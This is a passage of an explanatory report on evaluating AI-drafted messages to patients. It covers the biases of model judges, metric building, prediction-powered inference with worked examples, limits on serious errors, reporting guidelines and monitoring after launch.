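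The team then calculated that replacing the experts with a model judge would change 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons. Some of the changed ratings are ordinary one-point differences, and on nursing summaries most judges were as close to the experts' typical rating as the experts themselves were. But on summaries of medical reports the judge consistently rated accuracy too high, which would be a serious fault in a tool meant to stop inaccurate drafts.

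In the third test, judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive judge found 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, but it also raised many false alarms. The least sensitive, a model trained specifically on medical text, found 13%.

Model judges may respond to style in other fields too. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, had ChatGPT models score the quality of research articles from their titles and abstracts. Among 500 articles in clinical medicine, average sentence length correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with a human assessor's. In public health the figures were 0.23 and 0.07. Longer sentences may not have caused the higher scores, but the gap suggests that ChatGPT rewards complicated prose more than a person does. Model judges assess readability well, so this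 tendency is a greater risk when they assess general quality. A judge with this tendency could prefer the harder to read of two equally accurate messages to a patient.

Li and colleagues found similar problems across their review. Judges sometimes mistook fluency for accuracy, good organisation for completeness and a confident tone for professional credibility. Some also reported flaws that did not exist. A judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the draft, which is a practical risk because two thirds of the studies used an OpenAI model as a judge.

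Panels of model judges from different companies are a common remedy. *GPBam* (2026) reports earlier work on German law exams in which three models together agreed with expert marks better than the best of them did alone, by up to 0.15 on weighted kappa. But Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from their panel. A majority vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share. In *SycoEval-EM*, the panel matched the physicians almost perfectly on whether a model gave in, but it never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the two physicians gave to 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations.

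More detailed instructions also do not reliably make model judges more accurate. Detailed rules for each criterion made all six German judges less accurate when they gave ratings. Adding examples helped all six choose between two texts, but it made one judge worse at finding errors.

### Building a metric from about 80 ratings

AutoMetrics, the program by Ryan and colleagues, starts from people's ratings instead of fixed criteria and works in four steps:

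1. A language model reads a description of the task and the rated texts, then writes 17 candidate judges. Ten check a single criterion each, five follow a scoring guide, one learns from examples and one uses instructions that another program has refined.
2. A search picks the 30 most relevant measures from these candidates and the 48 existing metrics.
3. The program scores the rated texts on all 30 measures, puts the scores on a common scale and gives each measure a weight. It keeps the five with the largest weights, calculates the weights again and drops any of its own judges whose weight is negative.
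4. It writes a report that lists the weights and how well the combined score matches the ratings.

When measures on a common scale are combined into one score, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. Suppose that, for replies to patients, answering the question has a correlation of 0.4 with doctors' ratings, saying when to seek urgent help 0.3, and readability 0.1. After scaling so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are 0.78, 0.59 and 0.20. Now take a reply that is one standard deviation above average at answering the question, one below at saying when to seek help and two above on readability. Its score is 0.78 − 0.59 + 0.39, or about 0.59, which is above average because its readability helps make up for its weak advice on when to seek help. A clinic could avoid this by making that advice a separate requirement that every reply must meet.

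In the three datasets large enough to test, accuracy stopped improving at about 80 ratings. With Qwen3 32B as the underlying model, the combined score's tau with people's ratings ranged from 0.15 for code suggestions to 0.38 for product descriptions. A plain model judge reached 0.27 on product descriptions. A tau of 0.38 means the score ordered about 69% of pairs the same way people did. With GPT-4o mini, the combined score's tau for travel plans was −0.03, worse than the plain judge's 0.20, and the researchers had only 37 training examples for that task. When they deliberately damaged a text, its combined score fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

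Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric built with one model works less well when another model runs it, so a clinic would need to rebuild its metric after changing models. They also advise having experts look for measures that match the ratings only by accident. For high-stakes messages, a small set of ratings is also a problem because it may contain few unsafe drafts. If one draft in 20 is unsafe, 80 ratings will include about four. The program would then learn mostly to tell good drafts from slightly better ones, unless the clinic added more unsafe examples.

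## Combining metrics and experts in one evaluation

Evaluators of drafted messages nearly always consult experts, but they rarely plan how to combine expert judgement with metrics. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of drafted patient replies. All used human ratings, and ten also reported simple figures such as the length of the replies or the share of drafts that clinicians used. Six used more advanced measures, but only one of those set out to check whether the measures agreed with the human ratings. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a June 2026 review of health communication, still found expert rating to be the main method and called for evaluations that combine experts, users and metrics.

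### A study that matched the two

*Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework* (Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) is the only study in the review that did the matching. It tested the drafts that Epic's tool writes. Its framework covers aspects of a draft such as linguistic quality, content integrity and usefulness, and offers both human assessments and computed scores for each.

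In one study, researchers used 243 pairs of messages and drafts to develop and test the human ratings. They then compared ratings and scores on 42 messages for which they had the draft, the clinician's decision on whether to use it, and the final reply. A clinician rated relevance, factuality, completeness, coherence, clarity, brevity and toxicity. Programs calculated seven scores, including Flesch Reading Ease, a compression ratio, keyword matching, ROUGE and a toxicity score. Some ratings correspond to a score, as brevity does to the compression ratio, but factuality does not, because none of the seven scores tests whether a statement is true.

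The drafts did well on fluency, clarity and toxicity but worse on coherence and completeness. The scores correlated strongly with clinicians' decisions to use a draft. Hong and colleagues conclude that metrics could reduce the human work of evaluation but are not ready to replace it.

That conclusion rests on little data. With 42 messages, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be modest. Only one clinician rated the drafts, so nobody could measure inter-rater agreement. Part of the correlation may also be circular. If ROUGE compared the draft with the final reply, a clinician who started from the draft would have raised the score by keeping some of its words. A clinician's decision to use a draft is also weak evidence that the draft is safe, because doctors missed many planted errors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

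### Naming the decision

A better design starts from the decision the evaluation has to inform. Choosing between two suppliers requires system-level agreement with experts, and picking out risky drafts for a second reader requires item-level agreement. A hospital deciding whether to use a tool at all needs an estimate of how often the drafts are faulty and how serious the faults are.

The choice of measure matters because different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same change. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Afshar and colleagues in which a team revised the instructions to a drafting model. Clinicians then gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use the drafts more often. The revision was therefore a success if the aim was to reduce clinicians' dissatisfaction, but not if it was to increase use.

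McKinney and colleagues recommend writing the objective and, where possible, the pass mark into a protocol beforehand. They also recommend testing a locked version of the model, since a supplier may update it during the evaluation. Each case should be run more than once, they add, because the same message can produce different drafts.

### One job for each metric

Once the decision is clear, each metric should get one suitable job. It may be used to describe the drafts, to choose which drafts experts read, or to support regression testing, which means rerunning the same tests after every change to see whether anything got worse.

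| Measure | A job it can do | A job to keep it away from |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Describe how far drafts are from a target reading level | Judging accuracy |
| Repetition rate | Detect new stock phrases after a change of model or instructions | Judging a single draft |
| Edit distance | Describe how much rewriting drafts cause, and pick untouched drafts for review | Counting errors |
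| Similarity to a reference answer | Regression testing on a fixed set of messages | Approving a single reply |
| Model judge with narrow criteria | Flag drafts for experts to read | Giving the final verdict on safety |

*Poetic or Prosaic?* describes an evaluation that used several of these measures in a way close to regression testing. Thirty primary care physicians received drafts between September 2023 and August 2024, while the team revised the model's instructions in four phases. The team compared later phases with the first on BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, length and Flesch Reading Ease. Physicians also rated messages without knowing their source, and the team tested whether BERTScore agreed with those ratings.

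### Checking the metric on local texts

That last step is necessary even for a metric with a good record elsewhere. Hu and colleagues include a study by Liu and colleagues in which four primary care physicians rated replies to ten patient messages. GPT-3.5's replies had the highest BERTScore against the replies clinicians had sent. But the physicians rated GPT-4's replies highest, and both models' replies above the clinicians'. Similarity to the clinicians' replies was therefore a poor standard there.

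A model judge's accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee et al., 2026) compared eight model judges with physicians on five sets of answers to clinical cases. All the judges used the original studies' published criteria. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 87% of scores for answers to *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences, but on only 30% for another set, which physicians had scored on a 19-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 was too harsh on the conference cases, with an average score of 71% against the physicians' 88%, and slightly too lenient on emergency cases, with 82% against 78%. Raising Claude's scores to correct for its harshness on the conference cases would have made its emergency scores less accurate.

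The check should also match the level at which the hospital will use the metric. If the hospital will use it to compare two versions of a tool on the same messages, the metric's scores need to agree with expert ratings on the difference between the two drafts for each message. Scores and ratings can agree across all the texts only because both vary with how hard the messages are to answer, and the metric can still be useless for telling apart two drafts of the same reply.

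### What the experts should read

Experts should rate accuracy, omissions and the severity of any error separately, on a form short enough to finish. The survey at the University of California, Davis, took doctors a median of 38 seconds per note. Omissions need their own question because they were the most frequent fault in that survey, found in 18% of notes.

Most of the drafts experts read should be a random sample, since only a random sample can show how common faults are. Volunteer raters tend not to provide one. Taylor reports that the Davis doctors rated 356 of 7,545 notes, all from their own visits, and that most rated fewer than the 20 they had agreed to. If doctors skip the form on busy days, the sample will lack notes from their most rushed visits.

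Experts should also read extra drafts that clinicians sent unedited and extra drafts that a metric flagged. The unedited drafts may contain errors that nobody caught, and the flagged ones show what triggers the metric. Raters should not know why a draft was chosen, because they may read flagged drafts more closely. Planting errors in a few drafts would show how often raters miss errors.

Evaluators need to record how they selected each draft. Suppose experts rate 300 random drafts and find 27 faulty, then rate another 100 flagged drafts and find 80 faulty. Pooling the two groups gives 107 faulty out of 400, or 27%, about three times the 9% rate in the random sample, because flagged drafts are faulty more often.

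### A limit on serious errors

The evaluation also needs a limit on serious errors that applies however good the average score is. For instance, it could require that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error of severity 4 or 5 on the Davis scale, meaning one that risks serious harm if nobody corrects the draft.

The lower the limit on serious errors, the more drafts experts have to rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 random drafts without a single serious error (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05). If it wants to allow for one serious error in the sample, it needs 473. If experts find no serious errors in 50 drafts, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The Davis drafts would have failed by a wide margin, since 19 of the 356 rated notes had a serious error (95% interval about 3.4% to 8.2%).

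Whoever sets the limit must also specify whether it applies to drafts or to the messages clinicians send. An error rate of 1% in drafts becomes 0.65% in sent messages if clinicians miss 65% of the errors. A hospital that assumes its clinicians catch every error would accept a much worse tool than it should.

### One composite score or several

Combining all the measures into one score can help a hospital that has to choose between two tools. Fixing the weights beforehand makes the trade-offs explicit and makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. If evaluators compare two equally good tools on ten independent measures and test each at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. AutoMetrics learns the weights from people's ratings.

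The Davis pilot shows what a composite can hide. A note's total is the sum of four scores, one for each kind of error:

score = 1 − 0.2 × severity

A note whose only error is of the highest severity scores 3.0 out of 4, the same as a note with two mild errors (severity 2) and one trivial error (severity 1). The median score was 4.0. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 notes with a serious error scored 3 or more.

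Averaging can also hide a problem that affects every system. The six models in the osteonecrosis study gave accurate answers that were hard to read. Cao and colleagues reported accuracy, safety and readability separately, so it is clear that the answers need plainer language. In a combined score, the high accuracy could have offset the poor readability.

The two approaches can work together if the hospital applies the limit on serious errors first. Suppose tool A averages 4.6 out of 5 for overall quality and makes serious errors in 2% of drafts, while tool B averages 4.3 and makes them in 0.3%. With a limit of 1%, the hospital would reject tool A despite its higher average. If both tools had passed, it could have used the composite to choose between them. The hospital should still publish the separate ratings, because a supplier cannot tell from a lower total which fault to fix.

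### Correcting the metric with a sample of ratings

Metrics and experts can also work together in a single estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. A metric can score every draft but may be wrong, while experts can rate only a few drafts but are closer to the truth. The method uses the experts' sample to measure how far the metric is off, and corrects the metric's average by that amount:

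estimate = metric's average over all drafts + (experts' average − metric's average) in the rated sample

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 drafts that no expert has rated, and a metric flags 6% of them as faulty. Experts also rate a random sample of 300 other drafts from the same period:

| | Metric flags | Metric does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find a fault | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Experts find no fault | 3 | 270 | 273 |
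| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

In the sample, experts find faults in 9% of drafts and the metric flags 5%, so the metric's rate is 4 points too low. The metric flags 6% of all the drafts, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 4%, or 10%.

The estimate is more precise than one from the experts alone. Its standard error has a part from the 10,000 metric scores and a part from the 300 gaps between experts and metric:

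standard error = √(variance of the metric / 10,000 + variance of the gap / 300)

The metric's variance is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564. The gap is 1 for the 15 faulty drafts that the metric missed, −1 for the 3 sound drafts it flagged, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 18/300 − 0.04², or 0.0584. The standard error is then about 1.4 percentage points, compared with √(0.09 × 0.91 / 300), or 1.65 points, for experts alone. The error is smaller because the metric and the experts agree on 282 drafts, so the gap varies less from draft to draft and the estimate depends less on which drafts were sampled.

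If the metric has nothing to do with the experts' findings, the method makes things worse. Had the metric flagged 5% of the sample at random, the gap would have had a variance of about 0.129 and the standard error would have been 2.1 points, because the metric's flags would have added noise. The remedy is to give the metric a weight, usually written λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (metric's average over the unrated drafts − metric's average in the rated sample)

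A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the metric. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that makes the standard error smallest:

λ = covariance of metric and expert findings / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the metric]

Here n is the number of rated drafts and N the number of unrated ones. In the example, λ is 0.0355 / (1.03 × 0.0475), or 0.73, which gives an estimate of 9.7% with a standard error just under 1.4 points. If the metric is unrelated to the expert ratings, the covariance is 0, so the weight is 0 and the estimate uses only the expert ratings. With the best weight, the estimate is therefore never less precise than one from expert ratings alone. In practice evaluators have to estimate the best weight from the same few hundred ratings, so this guarantee is only approximate.

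The same 9.7% can be calculated without λ. Experts found faults in 80% of the flagged drafts in the sample and 5.3% of the others. If those shares hold for the 6% of drafts that the metric flags and the 94% that it does not, the overall rate is 0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 5.3%, or 9.7%. The extra flagged drafts improve the estimate of the 80%, and weighting the two groups by their real sizes keeps those drafts from inflating the overall rate.

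### How many ratings a metric saves

Chen, Guo and Li offer a rule of thumb for planning. If there are many more unrated drafts than rated ones, using a metric reduces the number of expert ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the metric's correlation with the experts. In the example the correlation is 0.57, so the expected reduction is about 32%. To get the standard error down to 1 point, the clinic would need about 820 ratings without the metric and about 570 with it.

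Under this rule, weak metrics save few ratings. In the Johns Hopkins study of plain-language summaries, Flesch–Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with readers' ratings, so using it would reduce the number of ratings needed by less than 3%. The best model judge, with a correlation of 0.56, would reduce it by about 31%.

The same idea works for comparing two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply it to machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six datasets from the field's annual competition. For each text, they take the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. They square the correlation between the two sets of differences and average the result over all pairs of systems. An average of 0.4 means that evaluators can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer rated texts. Gao and colleagues recommend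 using this average to choose among metrics, and it ranked metrics more stably than the usual system-level measures of agreement.

The correlation is squared, so its sign doesn't matter, and a metric that consistently scores worse text higher can still reduce the number of expert ratings needed. SARI ranked systems almost backwards on whether they answered patients' questions, so in principle it could be useful here. That doesn't make its rankings trustworthy, because the method still needs expert ratings to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

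### What the correction cannot do

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average, and a metric that improves that estimate may still be poor at identifying individual faulty drafts. In the example, the metric would flag 600 of the 10,000 drafts, of which about 480 would be faulty. It would fail to flag about 495 other faulty drafts, so a clinic that checked only flagged drafts would miss about half of the faulty ones. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on 27 faulty drafts, of which the metric flagged 12 (44%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 63%).

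The estimate also describes what the experts would have found if they had read everything. If they overlook a fifth of the faults, the estimate omits that fifth too, and correcting for this requires something like planted errors.

The method works badly for very rare events. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain about three serious errors, too few for the usual formula, which assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for small samples, but the test assumes differences between systems are symmetric, which is unlikely for rare errors. For the limit on serious errors, it is safer to count the experts' findings and use the calculation that gave 299 drafts.

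Finally, evaluators must not tune the metric on the ratings they use to correct it. If they do, the metric will match the experts better on the rated messages than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### Recent uses with model judges

Since 2025 researchers have mostly applied the method to model judges, which can score thousands of texts cheaply but are often biased in one direction. Gao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Boyeau and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues that uses the method to estimate how often one model beats another. They also cite work by other teams that uses it to estimate the quality of a single model. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings.

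*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to samples that depend on earlier results, which most versions assume they do not. Evaluators often use the results so far to decide which two models people should compare next, because a close contest needs more votes than a lopsided one. A clinic would face the same problem if it used its experts' latest ratings to choose which drafts they should rate next.

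Most of this work concerns translation or general comparisons of models. Chen, Guo and Li's biomedical examples involve cell types, blood pressure and skin images, not messages. The calculation does not depend on the subject, though, so a clinic can do it with a metric and a few hundred ratings.

### Teaching the judge from a few ratings

Expert ratings can also improve the metric. Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They adjusted only a small part of the model, using physicians' scores on 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the task with the 19-point scale, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%.

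Putting the physicians' examples into the judge's instructions did not work nearly as well. Five examples lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%. Most answers in the training examples had high scores, and when the team did not compensate for this, the judge drifted towards the most common scores. Agreement stayed about the same, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. A clinic with mostly good drafts would have the same problem.

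PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human ratings. But it learns to score like the physicians whose ratings it was trained on, including any leniency, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that leniency explains at least one generous score. On real emergency cases, its agreement with physicians rose but its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. They tested it on diagnosis and treatment decisions, so it is unclear how well it would judge messages to patients.

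Training the judge and correcting its scores work well together. A trained judge correlates better with experts, so the clinic needs fewer expert ratings, and prediction-powered inference removes any remaining average bias. The clinic has to split its expert ratings into one set for training and another for correction.

### Reporting the evaluation

Several guidelines list what an evaluation should report. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its developers drew up 12 key items by reviewing earlier studies and then seeking agreement among experts through anonymous surveys, according to *CHART guideline provides 12 key reporting items* (2025). The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, records that six journals published CHART at the same time.

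The osteonecrosis study shows the benefit of following CHART, because its description is detailed enough for another team to repeat it, or at least see why their own results differed. Cao and colleagues name the exact version of each model and the date by which they had collected the answers. They left the models' settings at their defaults, with web search on, and sent each question separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

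QUEST, by Tam and colleagues, is a framework for running human ratings. Drawing on 142 studies, it groups 17 qualities under five headings covering the information itself, how well the model understands and reasons, its style, the harm it might do, and trust. It divides the work into planning, then implementation and adjudication, then scoring and review. McKinney and colleagues value instruments like QUEST because studies that use the same one can pool their results. In 2024, Tam and colleagues considered it problematic to have language models evaluate other models' text, so QUEST gives little help with combining automatic and human evaluation.

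The primer by McKinney and colleagues, revised in October 2026, covers more of these topics. It recommends human checks on model judges, publishing the judge's instructions, and reporting readability alongside a measure of accuracy. It also recommends TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models whose items vary by study design, and advises against looking for a single universal metric.

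An evaluation of drafts should report whether clinicians saw the drafts before sending them, how the evaluators chose each group of drafts, and what share of each group the experts rated. Guidelines for chatbots may not ask for these details. Without the shares, readers can't correct for the extra flagged and untouched drafts when calculating an overall rate. A study that uses prediction-powered inference should also report the estimate from expert ratings alone, so that readers can see how much the metric changed the result.

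### After launch

A tool that passes its evaluation can still get worse. The supplier may update the model, the clinic may start using it for new kinds of message, and clinicians may check drafts less carefully as they get used to them. Li and colleagues therefore argue that language models in healthcare need continuous monitoring, and that this is only possible with automatic scores. Duke's SCRIBE framework for AI scribes combines expert review, automatic scores and simulated unusual cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models*. Rerunning a fixed set of unusual cases after each update tests situations that may not come up in an ordinary month.

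Monitoring by metric alone can miss a rise in faulty drafts, because the gap between the metric and the experts can change. Suppose that after an update the metric still flags 6% of drafts, but the new model's errors read more smoothly and the metric misses more of them. In that month's sample of 300, experts find 45 faulty drafts (15%) and the metric flags 15 (5%). The corrected estimate is 6% + (15% − 5%), or 16%, up from 10%, even though the metric's overall flag rate hasn't changed.

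Small samples limit how quickly a clinic can see such a change. With 300 ratings a month, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 2 points, so a rise from 10% to 12% would usually look like chance. Pooling three months' ratings reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points, but a gradual decline could then continue for half a year before it became clear. It makes sense to rate more drafts immediately after an update, when a change is most likely, and fewer at other times.

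Serious errors are too rare to track with this kind of chart. At a rate of 0.5%, a monthly sample of 300 would contain one or two, and a doubling of the rate would be hard to tell from chance. Clinicians who find a serious error should be able to report it from the screen where they edit the draft, and someone should read every report. The clinic also needs to decide before launch what number or kind of error will make it switch the tool off, and who has the authority to do so.
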